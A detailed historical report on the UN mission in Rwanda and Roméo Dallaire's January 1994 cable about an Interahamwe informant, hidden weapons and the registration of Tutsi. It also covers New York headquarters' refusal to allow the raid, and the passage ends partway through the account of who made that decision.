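# The January 1994 UN warning cable from Rwanda and the refusal to allow raids on arms caches

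## The peace agreement, the UN force and its orders on weapons, 1993

In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian brigadier-general who commanded the United Nations troops in Rwanda, told UN headquarters in New York that he intended to seize a hidden store of weapons. A militia informant had told him about it. The informant also had orders to register all the Tutsi in the capital, Kigali, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. Headquarters forbade the raid. Three months later soldiers, militiamen and civilians began a genocide of the Tutsi, during which they also killed many Hutu they considered moderate. They killed approximately 800,000 people in about 100 days, according to the Independent Inquiry that Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, led for the United Nations (1999). UN Peacekeeping's official history, *Historical Background*, gives a range of 500,000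 to one million.

Dallaire and his superiors disagreed over whether he had the authority to seize those weapons. The disagreement stemmed from a few words that diplomats agreed on in the autumn of 1993.

### The war and the Arusha Accords

Rwanda, a small and crowded country in central Africa, had a little over seven million people in the early 1990s, of whom about 85 per cent were Hutu, 14 per cent Tutsi and 1 per cent Twa. The groups shared a language and a culture, and families could move from one group to another until the Belgians, who governed until independence in 1962, required identity cards to state a person's group. Tutsi dominated political and economic life until 1959, when a Hutu revolution ended the monarchy. Many Tutsi fled the violence, especially to Uganda. By 1967 exiles had tried about ten times to fight their way back, and each attempt set off reprisals.

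Juvénal Habyarimana, an army officer from the north, took power in a coup in 1973 and ruled through a single party, the MRND. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. In its propaganda, the government then branded every Tutsi in the country an accomplice of the rebels. Some Hutu opposition politicians who wanted to talk to the RPF were also accused of treason. The MRND's youth wing, the Interahamwe, became an armed militia.

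Ceasefires did not last, but the Organization of African Unity and the Tanzanian government kept the two sides talking in the Tanzanian town of Arusha. On 4 August 1993, the Rwandan government and the RPF signed the Arusha Accords, agreeing to share power in a transitional government, hold elections after 22 months, bring the refugees home and merge their armies. The military protocol with the RPF, PA-X's *Protocol of Agreement between the Government of the Republic of Rwanda* (1993), set the size of the new national army at 13,000. Habyarimana, whose party ran a militia, was to stay on as president until the elections, so the UN would be working with his consent.

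Both sides wanted foreign troops to arrive quickly and oversee the agreement. They assumed that a "neutral international force" could deploy in about a month, although UN officials had warned them well before the signing that it could not. When a joint delegation pressed for a quick deployment in New York on 15 September, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali replied that even if a force were approved, it would need two or three months to arrive, and that Rwandans would have to rely on themselves until then.

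### Who answered to whom

The Security Council created the United Nations Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR) on 5 October 1993. Dallaire had been running a small observer mission on the Ugandan side of the border. He reached Kigali as force commander on 22 October, and an advance party of 21 soldiers followed five days later.

The head of the mission was the special representative, Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, a former foreign minister of Cameroon, who arrived on 23 November and had authority over all of UNAMIR, including the troops under Dallaire. The Department of Peacekeeping Operations in New York, called "headquarters" in this report, was above both men and was led by Kofi Annan. Under Annan, Assistant Secretary-General Iqbal Riza managed UNAMIR day to day, and Hedi Annabi headed the Africa section. Major-General Maurice Baril, a Canadian like Dallaire, was the Secretary-General's military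 adviser and received some of Dallaire's messages directly.

Annan answered to Boutros-Ghali, who answered to the Security Council. The Council has fifteen member states, five of which (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto a resolution. Only the Council could change UNAMIR's mandate, the tasks and powers it had given the force. Headquarters could interpret the mandate, and a commander in the field could dispute that interpretation. The governments that lent the soldiers also had authority over them, independent of the UN, and could call them home.

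### Chapter VI and Chapter VII

Diplomats classify UN military operations by two chapters of the UN Charter. Chapter VI covers the peaceful settlement of disputes by negotiation, inquiry and recommendation. Chapter VII covers threats to the peace and acts of aggression, and allows the Security Council to impose sanctions or authorise military force whether or not the government concerned agrees. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping, which developed over decades on three working assumptions: the parties consent to the force, the force stays impartial, and its soldiers shoot only in self-defence. People at the UN call this kind of operation "Chapter VI" and one with the power to compel "Chapter VII".

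A government that sends soldiers to watch a ceasefire has accepted a certain level of danger and equipped them for it. A force that may have to fight needs more soldiers and heavier weapons and armour. UNAMIR was sent to watch a ceasefire. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 872* (1993), which created it, does not invoke Chapter VII, and the preamble commits the UN to help "under peaceful conditions with the full cooperation of all the parties".

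### Three versions of the weapons task

According to the United Nations Inquiry's paraphrase of the Accords, the Rwandans asked for a neutral force that would guarantee the overall security of the country and help provide for the safety of civilians. The force was also to help track arms caches, neutralise armed gangs throughout the country, and recover all weapons distributed to civilians or acquired by them illegally. The two sides had already listed searches for weapons caches and the disarmament of civilians in June 1993, when they jointly asked the UN to start planning a force.

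The second version of the force's task came in a report (S/26488) that Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali sent the Council on 24 September. The force's general purpose, which he restated five days later in an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on Rwanda* (1993), was to help create a climate in which a transitional government could safely take office and work. Its weapons task was smaller than in the Accords. UNAMIR would help recover and verify arms through checkpoints and patrols in Kigali and in the demilitarised zone between the two armies. The Accords' task of tracking arms caches across the country does not appear in the Inquiry's summary of the report.

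The resolution of 5 October does not include recovering arms among UNAMIR's tasks, in Kigali or anywhere else. The closest it comes is paragraph 3(a), which requires UNAMIR to contribute to the security of Kigali, including "within a weapons-secure area established by the parties in and around the city". The government and the RPF are the parties who must establish that area.

The wording does not rule out a search for weapons either. "Contribute to the security" is broad, *inter alia* leaves the list open, and the mandate, according to the paragraph's opening, draws on the Secretary-General's recommendations, which had included arms recovery. Within months, Dallaire and headquarters read the clause in opposite ways.

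The change can be attributed to the United States with fair confidence. In the United Nations' *Rwanda Report* (1999), the Inquiry concluded that the United States had proposed several amendments that weakened the draft, including on the disarmament of civilians. The Inquiry also considered the draft weakened by the wording that the parties would establish the secure area. These changes were made in private consultations, and by the time the Council met, the printed draft already described the area as one the parties had set up. The French text (UN Security Council, 1993) calls it a "zone libre d'armes", an arms-free zone.

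No one publicly objected to the resolution. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand Two Hundred and Eighty-Eighth Meeting* (1993) covers a one-hour meeting on the evening of 5 October, at which the Council voted fifteen to none in favour. Rwanda's foreign minister, Anastase Gasana, spoke for both the government and the RPF. He said both found the Secretary-General's report "perfectly acceptable" and asked the Council to follow its recommendations, apparently without mentioning that the draft resolution omitted one of them. Cape Verde's delegate understood the resolution as approving the report's proposals, including disarmament. Brazil's ambassador found the mandate clear and realistic, and the American delegate, Edward Walker, was pleased that it was "tightly focused".

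### What two ambassadors remembered

Twenty years later, several of the people involved met at a conference in The Hague. In the transcript of one session, the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Inside the UN Security Council, April – July 1994*, two ambassadors disagree about how the clause came to be written.

Colin Keating, who had represented New Zealand, described "a very brutal negotiation". The first draft followed ordinary UN practice and defined the mandate only by referring to the Secretary-General's report. The United States, which had already bargained over the text with France, wanted something clearer. Keating did too, but for a different reason. The report mentioned security risks in Kigali and the mission's responsibility for dealing with them, and he wanted to know whether the troops could use force if a threat appeared. As he recalled, the British ambassador, David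 Hannay, said this was a matter for the rules of engagement (the instructions on when soldiers may use force) and the Council should keep out of it. The Americans then offered clearer wording, but returned the next morning with new instructions. They now argued that such clear wording would turn UNAMIR into a Chapter VII operation, which Keating understood the United States would veto. The text was left with the ambiguous sentence about the secure area.

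Hannay did not remember making the remark, but he stood by the principle. He said the Council had never negotiated rules of engagement for any peacekeeping operation, and the military would not accept it. His larger objection was that Keating was judging the decision by what happened later. In October 1993 the diplomats had a signed peace agreement, a ceasefire and a request from both sides for help in carrying out the agreement. If the Council had insisted on Chapter VII terms, he said, the Secretary-General would have had to write a new proposal for a different force with different equipment. Hannay conceded that, in hindsight, this might have been the right course.

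The Inquiry had independently found that American amendments weakened the text, which supports part of Keating's account. Keating heard from others afterwards that the new instructions came from the Pentagon. He was speaking from memory, and quoted the clause as "contributing to a weapons free zone in Kigali", which is closer to the French version than to the English one. Hannay did not deny that Washington had resisted a stronger mandate, but he doubted that a stronger one was on offer.

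The American argument, as Keating reported it, has a weakness, because the government and the RPF had themselves asked in writing for foreign troops to track arms caches and collect weapons from civilians. A force that does what the parties have requested is acting with their consent, so it is hard to see why the task itself needed Chapter VII. The problem would have arisen if a militia had resisted, or if the president had consented on paper but obstructed the work in practice. The soldiers would then have had to choose between fighting and leaving. Keating wanted the Council to address this situation, but the final wording leaves it open.

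Keating and Hannay also disagreed about the time limits. The Council set UNAMIR up for six months, but the mission would continue past the first 90 days only if the Council was satisfied, after a report from the Secretary-General, that the peace agreement was making real progress. Keating saw the limits as a "leash" that Washington had demanded in return for its reluctant support. They gave the Americans an easy way out, because the mandate could expire without a veto. Hannay replied that the short terms were meant to press Habyarimana to carry out the Accords, and Nigeria's former ambassador, Ibrahim Gambari, agreed with him on that point. The speeches of October 1993 give some support to both views. France's ambassador said that these precautions should prompt the two sides to work together, which is Hannay's explanation. Walker told the Council that American support would depend on substantive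 progress and that his government would work throughout to cut the operation's costs and numbers.

### Somalia

The Inquiry partly blamed the weak mandate on the Council's hesitance to support new operations "in the aftermath of Somalia". The phrase refers to two events in Mogadishu, the Somali capital, that accounts of Rwanda often conflate. On 5 June 1993, militiamen killed about two dozen Pakistani soldiers of the UN force in Somalia, on a day when the Pakistanis had gone out to inspect weapons stores. On 3 and 4 October, 18 American soldiers died in a battle that followed a raid to capture associates of the same militia's leader. The Americans were serving under United States command and were not UN peacekeepers.

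The Council voted on UNAMIR the day after that battle ended, but the battle cannot explain the whole mandate, because the UN and the United States were already cautious about peacekeeping. Boutros-Ghali had told the Rwandan delegation on 15 September that Somalia and Bosnia were making enormous demands on the UN for troops and that the organisation was in financial crisis. He sent the Council his recommendation for a reduced force on 24 September. In a speech to the General Assembly the week before the vote, President Bill Clinton called for tighter control of peacekeeping, with clear goals and timetables for withdrawal, as the French news agency AFP reported in *U.N. contingent would rise to up to 2,500 personnel* (1993). The American deaths may have strengthened this caution in the last hours of drafting, but Keating did not say on which day the new instructions arrived.

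In the chamber, Hannay said that "recent events elsewhere" had shown that the UN "cannot impose peace where there is no willingness to sustain compromise". He did not name Somalia, and he may also have had Bosnia in mind. The June killings in Somalia were the closer precedent for a mission that might have to search for hidden arms, because they began with a weapons inspection.

### Troops and equipment

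Dallaire led the reconnaissance mission that visited Rwanda from 19 to 31 August 1993 and estimated that the force would need 4,500 troops. The Rwandans asked for 4,260. Officials in New York did not believe the Council would agree to a force that large, and the United Nations Inquiry thought they were probably right. The American delegation had suggested a symbolic presence of 100, and even France, which had pressed for a UN operation, considered 1,000 enough. The Secretariat cut the number before the Council saw it, and on 24 September Boutros-Ghali recommended 2,548.

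The original estimate may have been too low. A week after the Accords, the UN published a report by Waly Bacre Ndiaye, its special rapporteur on summary executions, who had visited Rwanda in April. Ndiaye described massacres in which the attackers had targeted Tutsi solely because they were Tutsi, and discussed whether the word genocide applied. The reconnaissance team apparently did not know about the report. Dallaire told the Inquiry that he would have reconsidered his figures if he had read it, and acknowledged that his team had lacked the political competence to see what still divided the two sides.

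The figure of 2,548 military personnel was a maximum, to be reached in stages. Boutros-Ghali planned for 1,428 by the end of the first phase, the full number in the second, then a decline to about 1,240 and finally 930 as the elections approached. In October the Council authorised only the first contingent. It left later deployments to a review and asked Boutros-Ghali to look for ways to reduce the maximum. He put the cost of the first six months at 62.6 million dollars, and the force would be the UN's third largest in Africa, after those in Somalia and Mozambique, AFP reported.

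The Kigali battalion, made up of Belgians and Bangladeshis, was complete in early December. By 22 March 1994 UNAMIR had 2,539 soldiers and observers, close to its authorized limit. Most came from Bangladesh (942), Ghana (843) and Belgium (440).

The National Security Archive (2014), a research institute in Washington, published 17 of the mission's situation reports, which show what these soldiers had to work with. In the first, of 25 October 1993, Dallaire reported that he was renting vehicles locally and had a secure fax line but nobody qualified to install it. In January the mission reported shortages of vehicles and radios nearly every day. Most of the troops other than the Belgians had no flak jackets. The weekly report of 11 January 1994, the date of Dallaire's cable about the arms cache, described the force as "barely at the minimum viable level".

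Dallaire's military assistant, Major Brent Beardsley, later explained that a small force had to be mobile, so the planners wanted a rapid reaction company with about 16 helicopters and 16 armoured personnel carriers. Only eight carriers came, sent by the UN mission in Mozambique through the Tanzanian port of Dar es Salaam. On 11 January UNAMIR reported that its Bangladeshi contingent had no drivers with the right licence to collect them there, and on 14 January it reported that the shipment had slipped from 10 to 17 January. The carriers reached Kigali at the end of the month, and by the middle of March three were out of order. Two Belgian helicopters helped out in January. The UN's own two arrived around the beginning of April with civilian crews, who flew them away when the killing started. Dallaire therefore had very little in reserve if a raid went wrong, though UNAMIR may still have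 been able to raid a single house in January, since the Belgians were comparatively well equipped.

### Paragraph 17 and the weapons secure area

Hannay held that the use of force was a matter for the rules of engagement. Dallaire wrote those rules. His draft is dated 19 November 1993, and he sent it to headquarters on 23 November with a request for approval.

Most peacekeeping rules allow force only in self-defence, but paragraph 17 of this draft, written five months before the genocide, went much further. Dallaire foresaw ethnically or politically motivated crimes, such as executions or attacks on refugees and displaced people, that would "morally and legally require UNAMIR to use all available means to halt them". The paragraph did not clearly cover searches for hidden weapons, because it dealt with crimes in progress and all its examples were of violence. A commander who wanted to rely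 on it for a search would have had to argue that seizing the weapons was a way of stopping the crime.

Headquarters never gave a formal answer. Baril told the United Nations Inquiry that he had thought it a good draft, that he and his colleagues regarded such rules as guidelines, and that headquarters had no procedure for approving them. Dallaire concluded from the silence that his rules were in force, and the Inquiry considered this reasonable. Another senior UNAMIR officer said he had ignored the rules because they did not fit reality. The Inquiry's report is not quite consistent, since another passage describes the mission's rules as allowing force only in self-defence. Keating, who had wanted the Council to face the question in October, did not learn of the draft until long afterwards.

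Meanwhile the country was getting more dangerous. UNAMIR counted about 60 people killed in violent incidents in November and December, and its reports already described armed militia. In early December Boutros-Ghali had James Jonah, his under-secretary-general for political affairs, warn Habyarimana in person that the UN had information about plans to kill opposition members and would not tolerate it. Habyarimana denied that such plans existed. Jonah never learned where the information came from.

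The resolution had left it to the parties to establish the secure area, and they did so on 24 December 1993, according to UN Peacekeeping's history. The government and the RPF agreed to control arms within this area, in and around Kigali, which gave UNAMIR the zone mentioned in paragraph 3(a). A few days later, as the Accords provided, a battalion of RPF soldiers moved into the parliament complex in the middle of the capital, so both armies now had troops in the city. The Interahamwe, an arm of the president's party, had signed no agreement and was not one of "the parties" in the resolution's sense. Dallaire would hear about its weapons in January.

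## What the cable of 11 January 1994 said

### Warnings UNAMIR already had

On 17 November 1993 President Habyarimana opened UNAMIR's headquarters in Kigali and spoke to the press. That night attackers killed about forty people in four northern communes, including local officials. One attack took place right beside a UN observer post. At the end of the month attackers killed more than a dozen people in Mutura, in the north-west, according to Human Rights Watch's day-by-day list of warnings. Some of the dead were children who had climbed a volcano to fetch water.

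Politicians, army officers and the radio blamed the RPF for the massacres, but Dallaire had doubts. The radio reported the first massacre by the next morning, which he thought too fast for such a remote area, and the children's necks bore marks from the kind of rope soldiers carried. He gave this account in 2004 to the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), the UN court that tried leaders of the genocide, in testimony reprinted in Université Paris 1's *Annexe 16* (2010). He had no legal adviser and no means to investigate properly, and UNAMIR could not establish who the killers were. *Annexe 16* describes the victims as Hutu civilians, including MRND activists and newly elected local officials. Dallaire could therefore learn little from these massacres about any plan against the Tutsi, but he could see that someone could organise killings close to UN observers and get away with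 it.

At the end of December 1993, Boutros-Ghali told the Security Council about a "well-armed and reportedly ruthless group" near the demilitarised zone, and the American delegation wanted to know more. Dallaire replied to New York on 6 January 1994 that the November attackers had killed 55 men, women and children. In the reply, which the United Nations Inquiry later quoted, he said he had no definitive proof of who they were, but firmly believed they were well organised and prepared to commit premeditated murder. He saw no reason why it could not happen again elsewhere.

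By then Dallaire also had an anonymous letter, dated 3 December, from people who called themselves senior officers of the Rwandan army. They accused Habyarimana of a "Machiavellian plan". They wrote that more massacres would follow, beginning in areas where many Tutsi lived, and that the planners wanted these to look like ethnic unrest so that the RPF would break the ceasefire. They said the planners also meant to kill opposition politicians, including Faustin Twagiramungu between 5 and 30 December. Twagiramungu, who was still alive at the end of the month, led the main internal opposition party, the MDR, and was to be prime minister of the transitional government under the Arusha Accords. Dallaire could not identify the writers, but he reported the letter to New York.

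UNAMIR had already seized hidden weapons once. On 3 January Belgian soldiers under Colonel Luc Marchal, UNAMIR's Kigali sector commander, took a store of arms, ammunition and explosives, then returned them to the Rwandan army, which was said to own them. Belgian intelligence reported that leaders of the MRND, the army, the gendarmerie (Rwanda's militarised police) and the Interahamwe met on 7 January to discuss the seizure. They reportedly decided to move hidden weapons, keep some in the homes of loyal officers, and stir up trouble between the population and UNAMIR, especially its Belgian soldiers.

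The next day, a Saturday, the Interahamwe held a violent demonstration in Kigali. The city's sub-prefect took part, as did Presidential Guard soldiers in civilian clothes. The gendarmerie did not intervene. Its commander, General Augustin Ndindiliyimana, later explained that the crowd had many grenades and that people would have died in a confrontation. UN officers who met after the demonstration remarked that they had few means of dealing with such events.

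### Twagiramungu's contact

Late in the afternoon of Monday 10 January, Twagiramungu came to Dallaire's office and insisted on speaking to him alone, so they went out onto the balcony. Dallaire's memoir, *Shake Hands with the Devil* (2003), describes Twagiramungu as shaking with excitement and fear. He told Dallaire that he was in touch with someone inside the Interahamwe who wanted to pass information to UNAMIR. *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (Dobbs, 2014) identifies the go-between as Charles Ntazinda, a foreign ministry official and a founder of Twagiramungu's party, who was related to the informant by marriage.

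Dallaire sent Marchal to meet the informant and advised him to take an intelligence officer, because the man might be lying or setting a trap. Marchal received the informant that night in his own headquarters. The power was out, so they talked by candlelight, and Marchal recalled in Frontline's *Colonel Luc Marchal* that he felt like an actor in a James Bond film. UNAMIR code-named the informant Jean-Pierre. His real name was Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, and much of what is now known about him came out years later.

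At about ten in the evening Marchal arrived at the bungalow that Dallaire shared with Beardsley, his military assistant. Marchal had brought Captain Frank Claeys, a Belgian intelligence officer, and Major Henry Kesteloot, the operations officer of the Kigali sector. Marchal went through his notes for nearly two hours. While listening, Dallaire decided to go after the weapons. He then told Marchal to start planning.

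Dallaire never met the informant, as he told the ICTR in testimony reprinted in *Annexe 46*, a French-language collection of the evidence on Jean-Pierre. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, and some other retellings wrongly describe him doing so. His cable to New York, which he and Beardsley wrote late at night, was therefore his summary of Marchal's summary of one conversation.

### The date, the addressee and the subject line

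Dallaire dated the fax 11 January, but according to Dobbs it reached New York at 6:45 p.m. on the 10th. Kigali was seven hours ahead, so it was 1:45 a.m. on Tuesday the 11th there. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum lists the fax under 10 January, as number MIR 67. The timings in Dallaire's memoir don't quite fit. If Marchal finished at midnight and the drafting took more than two hours, as Dallaire remembered, the fax could not have gone before 2 a.m. The difference in dates matters because "tomorrow" in the text means the Tuesday that had already begun in Kigali.

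Dallaire addressed the cable to Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser, and marked it "Most Immediate". He later called this a risk and a breach of protocol, because he had never before sent such a cable directly to Baril under his own signature. The United Nations Inquiry, however, found that either the special representative or the force commander sent the code cables from Rwanda, and that Baril was among the usual recipients. Both accounts can be right if Dallaire began cabling Baril directly that night, since the Inquiry was describing the whole period from October 1993 to July 1994.

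Dallaire had not yet told Booh-Booh, the civilian head of the mission, and wrote that he would do so "first thing in morning to ensure his support". The informant had warned Marchal that the Interahamwe had spies in UNAMIR, including one on Booh-Booh's staff, but the cable does not mention this warning. Dallaire also worried about leaks in New York, because Rwanda's government had taken a seat on the Security Council on 1 January. This may be why the cable refers to Twagiramungu only as a "very very important government politician".

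In New York, the cable reached Annan, Riza and Annabi as well as Baril. Boutros-Ghali's office had a copy in its files, but he told the United Nations Inquiry that he did not see it until later.

The subject line, "Request for protection for informant", accurately described the one thing Dallaire was asking for. It did not mention a raid, or any threat to Belgian soldiers or the Tutsi.

### What the informant told Marchal

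Dallaire's cable, *Request for Protection of Informant* (1994), is two pages of short numbered paragraphs. In the first, he calls the informant a "top level trainer" in the Interahamwe, which is how the man had described himself.

Paragraph 2 describes the Saturday demonstration, which the informant said he had been in charge of. The organisers had hoped to start a civil war by provoking the RPF battalion in the parliament complex into firing on the crowd. Opposition deputies were to be assassinated as they entered or left parliament. The demonstrators were also to provoke the Belgian soldiers, and if the Belgians responded with force, "a number of them" were to be killed so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. Dallaire explains in his memoir that the Belgians were targeted because they were the backbone of UNAMIR, which would collapse without them, and because the extremists believed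 that Belgium would not accept casualties in its former colony.

None of this had happened on the Saturday, as Beardsley agreed under cross-examination in 2004. He said that UNAMIR had avoided the trap by pulling the Belgians back early. The informant said that he had never given the order to open fire because no clash with the Belgians had developed. The two explanations are compatible, but they also meant that Dallaire had to take the plan on trust.

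In the cable, Dallaire wrote only that "a number" of Belgians were to be killed. Many accounts, including his memoir, put the number at ten, but he wrote the memoir after Rwandan soldiers had murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on 7 April 1994.

In paragraph 3 Dallaire reported that the crowd had also included 48 army para-commandos and a few gendarmes in plain clothes, at least one MRND minister, and the sub-prefect. The army and the Interahamwe had supplied radio communications. According to paragraph 4, the informant had once served in the president's security, and the MRND now paid him 150,000 Rwandan francs a month (then worth about 1,500 dollars) to train militiamen. He dealt directly with the army's chief of staff and the president of the MRND for money and supplies.

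According to paragraph 5, the Interahamwe had trained 1,700 men in army camps outside the capital and scattered them through Kigali in groups of 40. The informant had trained 300 men since UNAMIR arrived, in three-week courses on discipline, weapons, explosives, close combat and tactics. If this was true, the army was building up a party militia while the government was supposed to be carrying out a peace agreement.

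### The registration of the Tutsi

The cable became famous for paragraph 6, which says that the Interahamwe's main purpose had been to protect Kigali from the RPF, and that since UNAMIR's mandate began, the informant had been ordered to register all the Tutsi in the city. The paragraph continues, "He suspects it is for their extermination." As an example, he said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes.

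The informant claimed first-hand knowledge only of the order to register Tutsi. He inferred that its purpose was extermination, and Dallaire was careful to report this as an inference. The figure of 1,000 was an estimate of how many Tutsi the informant's men could kill. The cable does not use the word "genocide", and it contains no order to kill the Tutsi, no date for a massacre and no name of anyone who had decided on one.

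It was reasonable to infer that the list was meant for extermination, since a militia preparing to defend a city against an army has little use for a list of all the civilians of one ethnic group. But the list could also have been used for arrests or intimidation, and the informant apparently did not say that his superiors had told him its purpose. Dallaire slightly blurred the distinction between inference and known policy in paragraph 7, where he wrote that the informant "disagrees with anti-Tutsi extermination", as if extermination were an established policy.

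Marchal remembered the informant making a more definite claim. He told Frontline that the informant had described his mission as preparing to kill Tutsi civilians, with lists of where they lived so that the militia could kill them at a code word. After the meeting, Marchal saw the Interahamwe as a "killing machine" that might kill 10,000 people, though he never imagined a genocide. He gave the interview after the genocide, so the cable, written within hours of the meeting, is better evidence of what the informant had claimed. Dallaire's memoir, like the cable, uses the word "suspected".

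Later writers have presented the informant's boast about how fast his men could kill as a planned rate of killing. The introduction to *January 11, 1994, Cable of General Dallaire to UN Headquarters*, a reprint on Encyclopedia.com, describes a plot to slaughter Tutsi "at the rate of 1,000 Tutsis every 20 minutes".

The informant told Marchal that he supported the fight against the RPF but not the killing of innocent people. He also believed that President Habyarimana did not fully control all elements of his own party. If so, some of the men responsible for the weapons might not obey him even if he ordered them to stop.

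### The weapons and the raid

In paragraph 8, Dallaire reported that the informant could show UNAMIR a "major weapons cache with at least 135 weapons". The informant had already handed out 110 others, only 35 of them with ammunition, and could say where they were. The weapons were G3 and AK-47 rifles from the army. The total of 245 was about one for every seven of the 1,700 trained men. The informant was willing to go to the cache that night if UNAMIR would protect him, his wife and their four children.

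The cable and Dallaire's memoir differ on the number of caches and raids. Dallaire later wrote that the informant had described four caches and that he had ordered Marchal to plan four simultaneous searches. Beardsley's testimony also gave the number as four. In the cable, Dallaire mentioned one major cache and a single raid, so his superiors in New York were judging a smaller operation than the one he remembered ordering.

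Dallaire announced the operation in paragraph 9: "It is our intention to take action within the next 36 hours". It would probably take place at dawn on Wednesday 12 January, a little over a day after the fax arrived. Politicians were due to try again that Wednesday to swear in the transitional institutions. The informant had warned that fighting might resume if the political deadlock ended, so violence could break out on the day of the ceremony or the day after. Dallaire wanted to act first, and he expected a successful raid to influence the negotiations.

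In paragraph 10, Dallaire recommended that the UN protect the informant and get him out of Rwanda. He wrote that his headquarters, which had no UN experience in such matters, "urgently requests guidance". He had not yet asked any embassy to shelter the family.

In paragraph 11 Dallaire wrote that he had "certain reservations on the suddenness of the change of heart" of the informant, and that the affair might be a set-up against Twagiramungu, whom he planned to see in the morning. Reconnaissance of the cache and detailed planning would follow late on Tuesday. Beardsley told the ICTR that the 36 hours were partly for checking the story, and that it would have been idiotic to raid on unverified information. He conceded that they had confirmed none of the informant's main claims when they sent the cable. But within days a UNAMIR officer saw some of the hidden guns.

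The numbering skips paragraph 12. Paragraph 13 is "Peux ce que veux" (roughly, "where there's a will, there's a way"), the motto of Dallaire's high school and of his old brigade, followed by "Allons-y" ("let's go").

### Did Dallaire ask permission?

In the cable, Dallaire said he intended to raid the arms caches and requested guidance on protecting the informant. The Inquiry noted that he asked for guidance on protection "but not on the previous one", meaning the raid. The cable's wording does not support later accounts that he asked permission to raid. The Mail & Guardian reported that he had when he testified in 2004, The Washington Times (2004) described him as "seeking permission", and Dobbs, who worked from the documents, writes of a "request for authority".

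In his memoir, Dallaire wrote that he wanted the cable to make clear that he "was not asking permission" and was only telling New York what he intended to do, as a force commander should. He told the ICTR that he believed he was within his mandate, but accepted that his superiors could intervene. He made both statements years after the genocide, when he had reason to present himself as a commander who had been ready to act, but they match what he wrote at the time.

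Still, officials in New York could understandably treat the cable as a proposal. Dallaire sent it more than a day before the planned raid, and "Allons-y" sounds like an appeal to a colleague as well as a declaration. The cable also gave no legal grounds for the raid, so Baril and his colleagues had to work out for themselves why the force commander thought he could carry it out. Dallaire lists several grounds in his memoir: the caches violated the weapons secure area agreement, arming militias violated the Arusha Accords, and his rules of engagement allowed force in defence of his troops and to prevent crimes against humanity.

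The difference between announcing a plan and asking permission would have mattered most if New York had not replied, because a commander who has announced a plan can go ahead without an answer. Dallaire had already treated headquarters' silence on his rules of engagement as consent, but this time headquarters replied the same evening.

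## Why headquarters forbade the raid

### The first reply, 10 January

Dallaire had written to Baril, but headquarters addressed its reply to Booh-Booh. The cable, marked "Immediate" and "Only", left New York in Annan's name on the evening of 10 January. According to the United Nations Inquiry, headquarters wrote that the information was a cause for concern but had certain inconsistencies, which the Inquiry does not list. Headquarters added, "We must handle this information with caution." It asked Booh-Booh for his considered assessment and ordered UNAMIR to take no "reconnaissance or other action, including response to request for protection" until New York gave clear guidance.

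The order stopped both the raid and Tuesday's planned reconnaissance, which Dallaire had intended partly as a check on the informant's story. Headquarters doubted the story but, for the time being, also forbade the most direct way of testing it. One argument for doing so was that soldiers who went to look at the cache might have walked into the trap that Dallaire himself had mentioned, or shown the militia that UNAMIR knew about the weapons.

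Headquarters also put Booh-Booh, the mission's civilian head, back in charge by asking for his view on a matter that his force commander had taken to New York without him.

### Booh-Booh's answer

Booh-Booh replied on 11 January that Dallaire and Abdul Kabia, Booh-Booh's political adviser, had met Twagiramungu, who expressed "total, repeat total, confidence in the veracity and true ambitions of the informant". This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because Twagiramungu led a rival party and, as Dobbs points out, had a political interest in discrediting the MRND. Dallaire had also feared that someone was using the informant to set up Twagiramungu, who could have been confident even if he was being deceived.

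Booh-Booh stressed that time was short. The informant had only 24 to 48 hours before he would have to distribute the arms. Booh-Booh asked New York how to handle the situation, including the request for protection.

In paragraph 7 he described Dallaire's plan more carefully than Dallaire had the night before. The troops would reconnoitre and rehearse, then carry out the operation "using overwhelming force". They would call it off if they saw signs of undue risk at any point in the preparations. This partly answered the fear of an ambush. But "overwhelming force" was probably an unlucky phrase, because soldiers use it to mean sending so many men that nobody resists, while the officials in New York wanted no force at all.

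### The second reply, 11 January

Headquarters answered later the same day, this time addressing both Booh-Booh and Dallaire. It could not agree to the operation in paragraph 7 because the operation clearly went beyond the mandate in resolution 872. It also refused permission to "extend protection to the informant", according to Dobbs.

According to the United Nations Inquiry, headquarters instead told the two men to ask for an urgent meeting with President Habyarimana if they considered the informant absolutely reliable. Before seeing him, they were to inform the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States and ask them to make similar démarches (formal diplomatic approaches).

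Booh-Booh and Dallaire were to tell Habyarimana that they had apparently reliable information about Interahamwe activities that clearly threatened the peace process. The militia was training subversive groups, deploying them in Kigali, and storing and distributing weapons for them, all of which violated the Arusha Accords and the weapons secure area. They were to assume that the president did not know about these activities, but insist that he investigate immediately and end them. He would have 48 hours to tell UNAMIR what he had done, including any steps to recover the arms. If any violence occurred in Kigali, Booh-Booh and Dallaire would have to bring the information to the Security Council, investigate who was responsible and make recommendations.

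Headquarters ended by stressing that the "overriding consideration" was to avoid any course of action "that might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions".

Booh-Booh had just reported that the informant expected to hand out the weapons within 24 to 48 hours. Habyarimana's 48-hour deadline would start only after he met the UN officials, so the militia could have distributed all the weapons before his answer was due.

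The instructions also left out the most alarming part of Dallaire's cable. In the Inquiry's summary, the points for the president cover training, deployment and weapons. They omit the order to register the Tutsi of Kigali and the informant's suspicion about its purpose, as well as the plan to kill Belgian soldiers.

The assumption that Habyarimana knew nothing was ordinary diplomatic tact, since it let him act without admitting anything. The informant himself had said that the president did not fully control his party. But Habyarimana had denied the plans when Jonah warned him about them in December, and headquarters was now relying on a second warning to him.

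### Who decided, and who knew

At the 2014 conference in The Hague, Riza described how the decision came about. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2014) reproduces the session. Riza said Baril brought him the fax and they discussed it with Annabi. He thought Isel Rivero, the desk officer for Rwanda, and one other person also took part. That person was probably Lamin Sise, the department's legal officer. Riza remembered "very high alarm" and some hours of discussion. The first reply left the same evening, so he may have been combining two days of discussions in his memory.

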